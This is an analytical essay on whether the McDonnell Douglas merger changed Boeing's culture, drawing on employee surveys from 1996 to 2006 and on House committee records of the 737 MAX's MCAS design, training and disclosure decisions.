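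Jim Albaugh, the head of the airliner division, explained the choice at the time by telling reporters that the technology for a new aircraft was ready but the "production system is not understood", FlightGlobal reported. Airlines wanted certainty about delivery dates, and Boeing didn't think it could build a new type fast enough. This was a reasonable worry for a company that had stopped production lines in 1997 and was by then three years late with the 787. Cost also mattered, as Boeing's chief financial officer said that new engines would cost only 10 to 15% as much as a new design, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

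Sash Tusa, an aerospace analyst, told the Gulf Times that Boeing launched the MAX "in a panic". The timing supports his account, since McNerney was chief executive both when Boeing preferred a new aircraft and when it gave up the idea five months later. Boeing's culture, pay plans and reporting lines can hardly have changed much in that time, but Airbus's order book did.

### What the Boeing of 1990 might have done

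Boeing had faced a similar choice in the 1980s. It planned an all-new 150-seat aircraft, the 7J7, and Shrontz was saving cash to develop it at a cost of around $4 billion. He told Fortune that "we'd rather obsolete our own products than let somebody else do it". But airlines wouldn't commit to the aircraft, and Boeing delayed it in August 1987 and never built it. In 1993 it instead launched an improved 737, which had a new wing and new engines but kept the 1960s fuselage. Its main competitor was the original A320. Boeing made much the same choice in 2011, when it faced similar competition.

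Boeing also took some big risks before the merger. Shrontz's predecessor, T. A. Wilson, committed more than the company's net worth to the 757 and 767 in the late 1970s. The 777 was another big risk, but Boeing designed it only after airlines rejected an enlarged 767. Boeing's leaders seem to have preferred improving an existing model when customers would accept one, and in 2011 customers were eager to accept one.

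If the Boeing of 1990 had been in the company's 2011 position, it would probably also have put new engines on the 737. But it might not have been in that position. Boeing was short of money, engineers and confidence in 2011 largely because of the 787, and it was after the merger that Boeing chose how to build that plane. The decision to fit new engines also did not determine how MCAS would work. Engineers decided that later, and competition with Airbus did not require them to rely on a single sensor.

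### A partial comparison with Airbus

Airbus sold to the same airlines and faced the same fuel prices, but it never merged with McDonnell Douglas. It put new engines on a 1980s design before Boeing put new engines on the 737, and the A320neo has had no crashes comparable to the MAX's two. This suggests that fitting new engines to an old design isn't reckless in itself, and that competition alone doesn't lead to disaster.

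But the two companies differ in ways that limit the comparison. Airbus began as a consortium of French, German, British and Spanish manufacturers, with heavy government support. It is now listed, but the French, German and Spanish states still own roughly a quarter of it, so its managers may have less reason to fear impatient shareholders. The A320 was also easier to improve than the 737. It stands higher off the ground, which leaves more room for large engines under the wing, and computers have interpreted its pilots' commands since it entered service in 1988. Boeing had to mount the 737 MAX's engines further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled and led Boeing to add MCAS.

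Airbus also answers to a different regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which took over certification from national authorities in 2003. But that agency also relies heavily on manufacturers' own engineers, so delegation doesn't clearly distinguish Airbus's case from Boeing's. Airbus has also had serious failures and, like Boeing, has struggled to coordinate a complicated project. Its largest airliner, the A380, entered service in 2007, well behind schedule, partly because engineers in different countries had used incompatible design software.

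### How hindsight selects the evidence

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with accounts of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told several groups of readers different endings, didn't tell another group how the war ended, and asked them all how likely each outcome had been. Readers who were told an ending rated it as more likely than the uninformed group did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

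The MAX crashes had a similar effect on accounts of Boeing. The Daily Beast's article, published two weeks after the second crash, says that Boeing decided to improve the 737 in the 1990s rather than replace it in a "post-merger reappraisal". But Boeing launched the improved model in 1993, and its May 1997 announcement already included it in the production plan. The writer had covered Boeing for nearly 30 years, but seems to have placed the decision after the merger because it looked like the start of the MAX story, which the merger was supposed to have caused.

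The interpretation of a remark can also depend on who made it and when. In 1995, before the merger, the Boeing executive Woodard said that he often had to remind employees that "technology does not sell airplane seats". If Stonecipher had said this in 1998, it would be a standard quotation in books about the crashes. Woodard was among the old Boeing executives whom Stonecipher later helped to push out.

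Accounts written in hindsight also leave out evidence that no longer fits. In 2000 many Boeing engineers wanted to build a giant airliner to compete with the A380, and they took the company's reluctance as a sign that financial concerns had prevailed. Boeing's managers said the market was too small, and they were right. Airbus ended production of the A380 in 2021 after delivering 251. Most later accounts omit this episode, although the decision came from the same managers and the same concern with cost.

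Critics were already blaming the merger in 1998 and 2000, so that account can't be entirely a product of hindsight. Hindsight also affects people who reject the account. Someone looking for signs of decline before 1997 will find dump trucks and misplaced fire extinguishers, but could find similar things at almost any large manufacturer.

### Pressure and choice

A critic of the merger can accept that Airbus and the airlines put pressure on Boeing and still argue that its managers chose how to respond. In 1987 Shrontz faced falling profits, a lagging share price and the corporate raider T. Boone Pickens, who already owned Boeing shares worth about $15 million and wanted permission to acquire as much as 15% of the company. Shareholders would have welcomed a buyback, but Shrontz refused, saying he would not "jeopardize the future of the company to pay off short-term investors". Boeing was also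 under pressure in 2013, but its managers resumed buybacks.

The MAX is another example. American's order explains why Boeing needed an aircraft quickly, but not the terms Boeing accepted afterwards. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest eventually had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* estimates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Southwest was a powerful customer with good reasons to want the clause, but Boeing could have refused it, or agreed to it and not let the cost influence the people designing the aircraft. When Boeing's managers were selling the 7J7 in 1987, they refused to offer airlines the easy return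 terms that American had won on existing models.

This reply is a strong argument against the claim that competition made the crashes unavoidable, but a weaker defence of the merger account, because a choice could have come from Boeing's pay plans or reporting lines as easily as from McDonnell Douglas's beliefs.

### What sped up after 1997

The other reply is that the merger could have accelerated a change that had already begun. NW Labor Press describes deregulation and Airbus as causes of Boeing's troubles but says no event was more significant than the merger. Grunberg told the newspaper that the arrival of so many people from McDonnell Douglas "seemed to change the ethos".

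Boeing's own targets give this some support. Before the merger, it mostly announced targets for costs and delivery times. In July 1998, it published financial goals, including a 7% net return on sales and a total return to shareholders in the top quarter of leading manufacturers (Boeing, 1998). Condit called shareholder value "the principal measure of our success". An engineer could pursue the earlier targets by improving a factory, but the return to shareholders depends on the share price, which managers can also raise in other ways.

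Boeing also changed how it filled senior posts. In 1994 The Christian Science Monitor noted that Boeing was keeping to its tradition of promoting from within. By 1999 outsiders held the top finance and personnel jobs, and a McDonnell Douglas executive was running the defence business, according to CNN Money (1999). Only one of the three came through the merger, but all of them arrived within about two years of it.

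The evidence on layoffs is less clear. Grunberg said that Boeing used to cut jobs when orders fell, and that layoffs became part of its strategy after the merger. But Boeing had begun to cut jobs for reasons other than a shortage of work before the merger. Shrontz attributed the cuts of May 1995 partly to more efficient ways of designing and building aircraft, and one analyst saw no sign that production would fall.

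The old Boeing was also partly responsible for the merger. Shrontz helped to create it before he retired, according to his obituary from BNN Bloomberg (2024). After the breakdown of 1997, Boeing might have adopted similar financial goals even without the merger. But Condit, who was well placed to know, doubted that he could have changed the company alone. "I don't believe I could have done it without someone like Harry," he told Useem in 2000.

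## What Boeing employees said from 1996 onward

In 1996, the year before the merger took effect, sociologist Leon Grunberg, psychologist Sarah Moore, political scientist Edward Greenberg and market researcher Patricia Sikora began surveying the people who worked on Boeing's airliners. They wanted to study how years of corporate upheaval affect workers, and the US National Institutes of Health funded the work. They repeated the survey three times, finishing in 2006, twelve years before the first MAX crash, so hindsight about the crashes can't have influenced the answers.

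### Who took part

The researchers mailed questionnaires to about 5,000 people, according to NW Labor Press. They drew the names at random from more than 80,000 Boeing employees in the Puget Sound area around Seattle, and the sample included machinists, engineers, computer specialists and managers. They also held about 60 interviews and 20 focus groups. Cascade PBS's *Survivor's guilt at Boeing* says that 3,500 employees took part at the start. If all of them answered the first questionnaire, the response rate was about 70%, which is high for a mailed survey.

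The researchers could also follow individuals over time. *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects* (Grunberg, Moore and colleagues, 2008) reports on 525 white- and blue-collar workers who answered all four surveys. Its full title calls the employer only "a Large Company", but the authors, the ten-year period and the number of surveys match the Boeing study. Cascade PBS gives 525 as the number of original participants who still worked at Boeing. That is probably a misunderstanding, because some people who stayed must have skipped a questionnaire.

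Nearly all of these people came from Boeing's part of the merged company. The sample didn't include the McDonnell Douglas plants in St. Louis and Long Beach, so the study can show how Boeing's employees reacted to the merger. It can't show whether McDonnell Douglas's employees had different beliefs, as people who say the merger imported a culture assume.

The first survey is also a better baseline for measuring the merger's effects than for describing the old Boeing, because by 1996 employees had been through nearly ten years of cost cutting under Shrontz and may already have lost some faith in the company.

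### Morale fell, then mostly recovered

Greenberg and colleagues found that job satisfaction and commitment to the company fell sharply, while stress surged. NW Labor Press reports that employees also became less involved in their jobs and more interested in their lives outside work. Grunberg told the newspaper that morale had collapsed "across the board, from engineers to machinists".

A fall in every group suggests a cause that affected everyone. If employees were mainly upset that finance had displaced engineering, engineers should have been more upset than machinists. Grunberg blamed a "careless, cavalier attitude to layoffs", in which Boeing would hire several thousand people and lay off several thousand a couple of years later.

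Moore didn't think that lean production, which Boeing had borrowed from Toyota, had hurt morale in the same way. Employees did make fun of its methods. One programme asked workers to sweep their work areas, and Moore said people stopped taking such initiatives seriously because another was always coming. But the methods sped up production. In 1999 three shifts of workers needed 22 days to assemble a 737, and by 2005 two shifts could do it in 11. Boeing became much more efficient while its employees were, on average, unhappy with the company.

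Morale then improved. Boeing launched the 787 in 2003, and its finances had recovered by the last survey. Grunberg and colleagues found that most of the attitudes the 525 workers held towards their jobs and the company had returned to their levels in the first survey. Many measures of health and family life showed more lasting changes, some for the better and some for the worse.

This recovery suggests that Stonecipher did not permanently change how employees felt about Boeing. Their attitudes seem to have followed the company's fortunes, falling when jobs were at risk and rising when orders came in. Grunberg said that the 787's more than 800 orders had made people's jobs look more secure. But higher satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean that employees had gained more say in how Boeing designed aircraft.

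The 787 also shows that morale reveals little about the quality of the work. In 2006 employees were optimistic about the aircraft, even though Boeing was outsourcing it against the warnings of some of their colleagues. Moore said many of the programme's problems weren't yet visible. An executive relying on that year's survey would have had no reason to worry about the 787. The same caution applies to Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026), a report on a company survey from November 2025.

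### Layoffs and the people who left

Boeing's workforce shrank by about a third in the six years after the merger, according to the University of Puget Sound, where Grunberg and Moore taught. The two researchers found that employees who left were generally less depressed, slept better and had fewer chronic health problems than those who stayed, even though some of them hadn't found new work. Cascade PBS reports that depression scores were twice as high among those who stayed. Grunberg and Moore had expected the people who lost their jobs to suffer most, as earlier research on unemployment suggested.

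Moore told NW Labor Press that the researchers had measured everyone at the beginning, and that those who stayed had more depression and higher blood pressure even after allowing for age and health. This makes it less likely that Boeing had just kept people who were already in worse health, but Moore added that causes are hard to prove in a study like this. People who were doing well after leaving Boeing may also have been more willing to answer another questionnaire. The researchers warned that the result might not hold in a worse job market, such as that of 2010, when their book came out.

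Cascade PBS attributes much of the difference to survivor's guilt, the distress of escaping a misfortune that others suffer. The university puts more weight on uncertainty, because people who had left no longer had to wonder whether they would lose their job the next day. In *Differences in Psychological and Physical Health Among Layoff Survivors* (2001), Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg studied 2,279 workers at a large organization that was cutting jobs. They argued that survivors differed in important ways depending on how layoffs had affected them, which makes a single explanation for all of them less likely.

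The layoffs also harmed the managers who carried them out, some of whom were emotionally numb or stressed for up to three years. One former manager reported facing a fourth round of layoffs in six years just before leaving, and having concluded that "Boeing was not being managed properly". So at least some managers did not adopt the beliefs of the executives whose decisions they carried out.

The layoffs could have affected engineering even if engineers' views on good design stayed the same, because an engineer who might be laid off next has a reason to avoid delaying a programme. This is plausible, but the comparison between employees who stayed and those who left measured their health, not their willingness to report problems.

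### What employees said in their own words

The interviews and written comments show what people meant when they said they were less committed, but only the surveys measured how common an attitude was.

For some employees, loyalty to Boeing was a matter of fairness. Several told the researchers some version of "If I'm just a number to them, then they're just a paycheck to me." Useem had written in 2000 that Boeing's people "swallowed unspectacular pay for the glory of flight", and an employee who felt that the company had broken its side of that bargain might reasonably want to stop keeping theirs.

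Others were upset about the direction of the company. In a comment on the 2006 survey, one manager wrote of the period since Stonecipher's arrival, "We lost our way, our moral compass, our business vision." On average, most attitudes had recovered by then, but some employees remained angry. One engineer, however, called the commitment to build the 787 the most important change at Boeing in ten years, because it showed that the company still had the faith to invest.

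A minority of employees liked the new Boeing. Moore said some people thrived in it, and the university's account describes employees who were glad to see the company give up a paternalistic and somewhat "lazy" culture for one focused on winning. *Turbulence* (2010) includes these people but is mostly critical of the changes.

Engineers who spoke to Grunberg and Moore in 2012 still talked about aircraft with affection. *Book explores working at Boeing*, an extract from Grunberg and Moore's second book, quotes one engineer with sixteen years at Boeing who described getting "teary eyed" at the first flights of the 777 and the 787. It also quotes a 59-year-old who enjoyed competing against Airbus's engineers and said, "I like the competition; the company doesn't." Grunberg and Moore think this affection for aircraft softened the damage done by the new corporate culture, and that few other companies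 have anything like it.

Cynthia Cole worked at Boeing for 32 years as a test and systems engineer and once led SPEEA, the engineers' union. In WBUR's *For Boeing, A New CEO — And The Same Unresolved Issues* (2020), she recalled that the "most important thing was doing the job right", and that engineers expected profits to follow. She would refuse to sign the paperwork for a flight until problems had been fixed. She said engineers were "appalled" by the changes after the merger and that this was partly why they went on strike in 2000. Her account agrees with what engineers said at the time, but she gave it after the crashes, and she had taken a side as union president long before the crashes happened.

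### People hired before and after the merger

A company's culture can change because its employees change their minds, or because it replaces them with people who think differently. The 525 workers who answered every survey had all joined by 1996, so their answers could only show the first kind of change. Grunberg and Moore's second book, *Emerging from Turbulence* (2015), has more about replacement.

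*Emerging from Turbulence* (2015) draws on surveys and on interviews with 85 employees. It presents 36 workers at length and, according to Publishers Weekly, groups them by when they worked at Boeing and for how long. KNKX's *New Book Explores Changing Attitudes Among Boeing Workers About The Company* reports the main finding, that new hires almost always rated Boeing's culture more positively than people who had joined before the merger, and seemed more understanding of the company's concern with profit. A 27-year-old mechanic who had been there a year and a half said in 2014 that profits were the company's number one goal. "I know it sounds cold, but it's true," he said. "I don't think there is anything wrong with that."

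The mechanic's view closely matches Stonecipher's, but nobody had to persuade him of it. He joined a company that already worked this way and found it normal. If enough employees like him replace people who remember the earlier Boeing, the workforce as a whole becomes more accepting of financial priorities, even if every older employee rejects them until retirement.

Replacing employees can also make a company look healthier than its longtime employees think it is. Suppose longtime employees rate the culture 3 out of 5 and new ones rate it 4. If the share of new employees grows from a tenth to half, the average rises from 3.1 to 3.5, although nobody has changed their rating.

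But new hires may have liked Boeing better for reasons that had nothing to do with the merger. According to the University of Puget Sound's *Boeing’s 100th anniversary this year is marked by a new book* (2016), the new hires in the book had been at the company for less than five years, and many were young and pleased to have a job at a difficult time. They hadn't lived through the layoffs. People often like a new job more than one they have held for twenty years, and new employees might have rated Boeing higher than older ones in 1985 too. It would be more informative to compare the new hires with people who had been at Boeing for less than five years in 1996.

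Attitudes to work also differed by age among the new hires. Those born from 1982 onward said they worked to their full potential for 66% of the day, compared with 75% or more for older new hires. Of the younger group, 71% agreed that they missed work only when necessary, compared with 80 to 86% of the older groups. They had all joined the same company at about the same time, so the merger can't explain these differences. If age affects attitudes to effort this much, it could account for part of the gap in how older and newer employees saw the culture.

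The finding is also about how people rated Boeing, not how they would design an aircraft. An engineer hired in 2010 could accept that Boeing exists to make money and still refuse to approve a system that depends on one sensor. Grunberg and Moore worried that managers and younger workers lacked respect for "tribal knowledge", the unwritten skills of experienced staff. If so, new engineers might have made worse decisions from lack of knowledge rather than lack of care.

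### What else was happening at Boeing

The researchers surveyed only Boeing, so they couldn't compare it with a similar manufacturer that had not merged. Research elsewhere suggests that layoffs alone could have produced much of what they found. *Survivor Reactions to Organizational Downsizing* (2001) followed 106 managers through a round of job cuts and found that the cuts generally had a significant effect on their attitudes. According to Hurt's New York Times review (2010), *Turbulence* dates the end of the old harmony between American companies and their workers to the arrival of globalization. Grunberg and Moore's second book also presents Boeing as one example of a change across American business. If employees at other companies lost faith in the same way without a similar merger, the merger explains less of what happened at Boeing.

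The merger's effects are just as hard to separate from those of other events at Boeing. Between the first survey and the last, the company stopped its production lines, announced mass layoffs, went through the engineers' strike and moved its headquarters. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 then caused a slump in air travel and airlines put off buying aircraft, so employees would have been anxious in 2002 under almost any management.

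Dropout probably made the recovery look stronger than it was. Of the 3,500 people who started, 525 (15%) took part in all four surveys. Some of the others left Boeing, and the unhappiest employees had the most reason to leave. Disillusioned employees may also have stopped answering the surveys. Dropout is unlikely to explain the earlier fall in morale, though, because losing unhappy people should have raised the scores.

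The researchers were also more interested in employees' welfare than in aircraft safety. *Turbulence* has chapters on layoffs, managers, women's roles and well-being, but none of its nine chapter titles mentions product safety. In their second book, Grunberg and Moore acknowledge that it is hard to find conclusive evidence that disengaged workers harm a company, because many other things affect productivity and profit. Conclusive evidence that disengagement contributes to crashes is at least as hard to find, because crashes are much rarer than poor financial results.

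### Did engineers stop caring about good design?

The engineers who had joined Boeing before the merger probably did not stop caring about engineering. They went on strike partly because they felt the company no longer respected their work, and at least some of them were still moved by new aircraft twelve years later. The 787's effect on morale also fits this, since people who had stopped caring would have had less reason to be excited by a new design, although job security explains some of the effect.

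The employees interviewed usually complained about what Boeing wanted from them. One veteran technical employee told Grunberg and Moore that the company no longer wanted the best people: "Boeing used to be about exceptionalism—now it's about average." The wording suggests that the employee had not adopted the new standard.

There is less evidence that these engineers lost influence. One sign is that Boeing did not heed warnings about outsourcing the 787. Another is that around 2010 the company told The Seattle Times it was hiring consultants to end a climate in which employees were sometimes reluctant to speak up or ask for help. The consultants appeared to be from the same firm Boeing had used after the merger, about when Greenberg and colleagues think the silence began. Many of Boeing's FAA delegates also perceived undue pressure in 2016, which suggests that their standards differed from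 their managers'.

But engineers can care about good design without fighting for it. The surveys found that employees had become less involved in their jobs, and Grunberg and Moore saw "a great deal of unused potential work effort" at Boeing. An engineer might hold the same standards as in 1996 but make one objection where he or she would once have made three. The design would then get less scrutiny, even though the engineer hadn't adopted new beliefs or been overruled by managers.

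Grunberg told WBUR that the pursuit of shareholder value spread "across the whole management ranks". If so, beliefs did change among the managers who decided how to respond to engineers' objections. He based this claim on what employees told him about the finance staff who had come to dominate the company, but employees can judge their managers' conduct better than their beliefs. The unhappy managers in his own study show that the change was not complete.

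There is even less evidence about engineers hired after the merger. They seem to have been more comfortable with a company that put profit first, but the best-known statement of that attitude comes from a mechanic. By the time Boeing was developing the MAX, thousands of older employees were retiring, including Cole in 2010, and new hires had never worked at the Boeing she described.

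## How the 737 MAX decisions were made

Investigators obtained years of e-mails, meeting notes and design documents about MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. Unlike surveys, these records can show what happened when somebody at Boeing doubted a particular design.

### What MCAS was for

The 737 sits low because Boeing designed it in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The previous generation's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher. It also lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches.

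An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the aircraft or wing. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In their new position, the MAX's engine housings produced some lift ahead of the wing at high angles of attack, which pushed the nose up and increased the angle further.

FAA rules require the forces on the control column to change smoothly in a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot tightens a turn at high speed. On the MAX, the column's resistance weakened as the pilot pulled. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, found that they didn't solve the problem, and turned to software.

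MCAS read the angle of attack from a sensor on the side of the nose. If the angle was too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots raise the nose by pulling the column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, so if it tilts far enough, pulling the column can't counteract the tilt.

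Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and didn't check it against the other. In the version that entered service, one activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the stabilizer switches on the column, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again. If a pilot undid only part of each movement, each cycle left the stabilizer pushing the nose further down. The stabilizer could move just under 5 degrees in total in that direction, so two activations with little correction in between could take it to its limit.

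Pilots could stop MCAS altogether with two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's motor. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to adjust the stabilizer.

### How it failed in flight

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air MAX. Indonesian investigators later concluded that an earlier repair had left the sensor about 21 degrees out of calibration. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognized the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and the plane landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

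The next crew therefore faced the same fault without knowing how the previous crew had dealt with it. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left sensor began giving false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS triggered four times in about six minutes. These pilots did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying very fast and they couldn't move the stabilizer far enough by hand. They reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

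### The House report and the decisions it documents

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed account of how Boeing designed this system. Democratic staff wrote it, drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Republican members did not endorse it and called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

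The e-mails and meeting notes quoted in the House Transportation Committee staff's report are strong evidence, no matter who selected them. The staff's conclusions, such as that Boeing had a "culture of concealment", need more caution, as do politicians' summaries. In the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), its chair, Peter DeFazio, blamed pressure to "deliver profits for Wall Street" as well as competition with Airbus. The staff's summary of the pressures on the MAX focuses on competition with Airbus.

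This section refers often to four Boeing employees. Keith Leverkuhn ran the MAX programme from 2013 to 2018, and Michael Teal was its chief project engineer. Mark Forkner, a technical pilot, worked on manuals and training. Scott Campbell was the 737's general manager in 2018. The table lists the main decisions in order, with the causes the record best supports. "Silence" means keeping a known problem from people who needed to know about it.

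| Date | Decision and who made it | Stated reason | Known dissent or warning | The record points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Boeing promises Southwest a discount if the FAA requires simulator training | None published | None known | Cost |
| July 2012 | The MAX programme cuts 2,000 hours of avionics testing | Lower costs | None known | Cost |
| November 2012 | Engineers keep assuming that pilots will react in about four seconds | FAA guidance and typical test results | A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic" | Engineering mistake; silence |
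| February 2013 | Managers reject a computed check on airspeed | Cost and the risk of simulator training | The engineer who proposed it | Cost |
| May 2013 | Teal asks senior engineers to help keep pilot training to 16 hours or less, without a simulator | A requirement of the programme | Some foreign airlines later asked for simulator training | Cost |
| June 2013 | A team, with a unit member's agreement, plans to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system | Avoiding "greater certification and training impact" | None known | Cost; silence |
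| By December 2015 | Engineers let MCAS rely on one sensor | They expected pilots to manage a false activation | A unit member asked whether one failed sensor could affect MCAS | Engineering mistake; reporting lines |
| 30 March 2016 | Leverkuhn and Teal approve greater authority for MCAS at low speed | Meeting FAA requirements for handling near a stall | In June, employees asked about false readings and repeated activation | Engineering mistake; reporting lines |
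| 30 March 2016 | Forkner asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agrees | MCAS would operate only far outside normal flight | None known at the time | Cost; reporting lines |
| August 2017 | Boeing, with a unit member's consent, postpones repairing a sensor warning until 2020 | Combining the repair with the launch of a later model | None known | Silence |
| July 2018 | Campbell declines to halt production | "The military is not a profit-making organization", by the complainant's account | Ed Pierson, a senior plant supervisor | Schedule |

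### Simulator training as a design goal

The FAA sorts the training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft into five levels, A to E. Level B consists of lectures, presentations or computer lessons, while Level E requires a full simulator or an aircraft. Teal told committee staff that Level B was a "design objective" for the MAX. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training that it estimated would take about two hours.

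MCAS threatened this objective. In a May 2013 e-mail, Teal listed 14 open risks, including the possibility that changes connected with MCAS would lead to more training. A few weeks later, a group of Boeing employees recorded the problem in a company database as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically.

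Boeing told the House Transportation Committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA and expressly called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system from regulators and that the description was technically accurate. The June 2013 plan was therefore to choose the accurate description that would attract the least attention, and the participants wrote down that they were doing this to limit training and certification work. The Indonesian investigators described one practical danger of thinking about MCAS this way, because a crew that had never heard of it might mistake its movements for Speed Trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

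Boeing had several financial reasons to avoid a simulator training requirement. Its contract with Southwest promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken about 7 to 8% of the profit. Airlines would also have had to pay for the training. In February 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because there were too few simulators.

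He campaigned hard against it. In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing "will not allow that to happen", and that December he claimed to be saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award in September 2016 for helping develop the Level B course. It also gave Teal restricted stock after the MAX's first flight, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. People in both jobs could gain from the outcomes Boeing wanted, as the incentives view would predict.

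Simulator training might not have prevented the crashes. A session that covered only ordinary flying would have taught pilots nothing about MCAS. They would have needed to practise with a false sensor reading, and Boeing had not tested that combination of failures in a simulator.

The rejected airspeed check is a clearer case of managers overruling an engineer for commercial reasons. The 787 already had this check, which calculates airspeed independently so that pilots or computers can spot a false measurement. Managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and the chance that it would require simulator training. But nobody has shown that it would have stopped MCAS from acting on a bad angle-of-attack reading.

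### Four seconds or ten

Boeing's use of one sensor depended on an assumption about pilots. Under FAA guidance, engineers classify a failure by its effects. A catastrophic failure must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A failure with "major" effects may happen as often as about once in 100,000 flight hours, and relying on one sensor can be acceptable.

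Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major hazard because it expected pilots to notice and correct it quickly. FAA guidance suggested a response within about four seconds. If pilots took much longer, the same failure could destroy the aircraft, and a design that depended on one sensor would no longer be acceptable.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and by then the aircraft was going too fast to recover. Boeing recorded the result in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the unit members who acted for the FAA knew about it. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the document.

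An aircraft has to be safe for slow pilots as well as typical ones. If even one professional test pilot needed ten seconds to react, Boeing had reason to find out how many airline pilots would. An engineer could still have taken this for an unusually slow reaction, because the same document gave about four seconds as typical. The test also involved an earlier version of MCAS that worked only at high speed.

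In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions, it moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have done but did not simulate the sensor failure behind the movement. The test conditions were therefore much easier than those on the two accident flights, where the false sensor reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude.

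The original assumption looks like an ordinary engineering mistake. The Indonesian investigators noted that it was consistent with industry guidelines, so engineers at another manufacturer might have made it too. Boeing's failure to pursue the ten-second result is harder to excuse, because by 2015 the company considered the result important enough to write down but did not reconsider the design.

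### How the questions about MCAS were answered

The first version of MCAS activated only when it detected both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees. Boeing then found that the MAX also needed MCAS near a stall at low speed, where g-forces are normal. In March 2016, it removed the g-force condition at low speed and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, which meant that one false sensor reading could trigger a much larger stabilizer movement.

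Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after the change. Teal, who approved the change with Leverkuhn, later told committee staff he hadn't known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the engineers but didn't directly supervise any of them, saying that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

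In December 2015 a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot during a test flight, an adviser to the unit members asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

That week another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Both aircraft later crashed this way.

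In these exchanges, colleagues, including test pilots, reassured the people who had asked, and the questions went no further. Unlike with the rejection of the airspeed check, the record doesn't show a manager silencing anyone to save money. This would be expected under the structural explanation, because nobody was required to take an unresolved doubt to the FAA or the chief project engineer. But a shared habit of accepting the first reassuring answer would produce the same e-mails, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the record.

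### What pilots and airlines weren't told

About three hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign, Forkner e-mailed an FAA official to ask if Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. He said MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which had been a fair description of the old version. The official agreed to the request, and did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

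The House Transportation Committee could not establish that Forkner knew about the approval, though the timing looks suspicious. In November 2016, after MCAS had activated at low speed in a simulator session, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", which suggests he had not known. Yet in January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another document, the table of differences between the MAX and its predecessor. Poor communication within Boeing may explain his first request, but it is much harder to explain the second that way.

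Muilenburg told Congress in 2019 that the company had wanted to teach pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. This reasoning has some merit, because manuals can be too long. In 2012, Boeing had also planned a cockpit light to show when MCAS had failed to activate, but then combined it with the Speed Trim warning. A separate light would not have identified a false activation, but pilots would have learned from it that MCAS existed.

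The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet lacked it. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the error. It discovered the fault in August 2017 and prepared a notice to customers but never sent it, a silence that is hard to blame on cost. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

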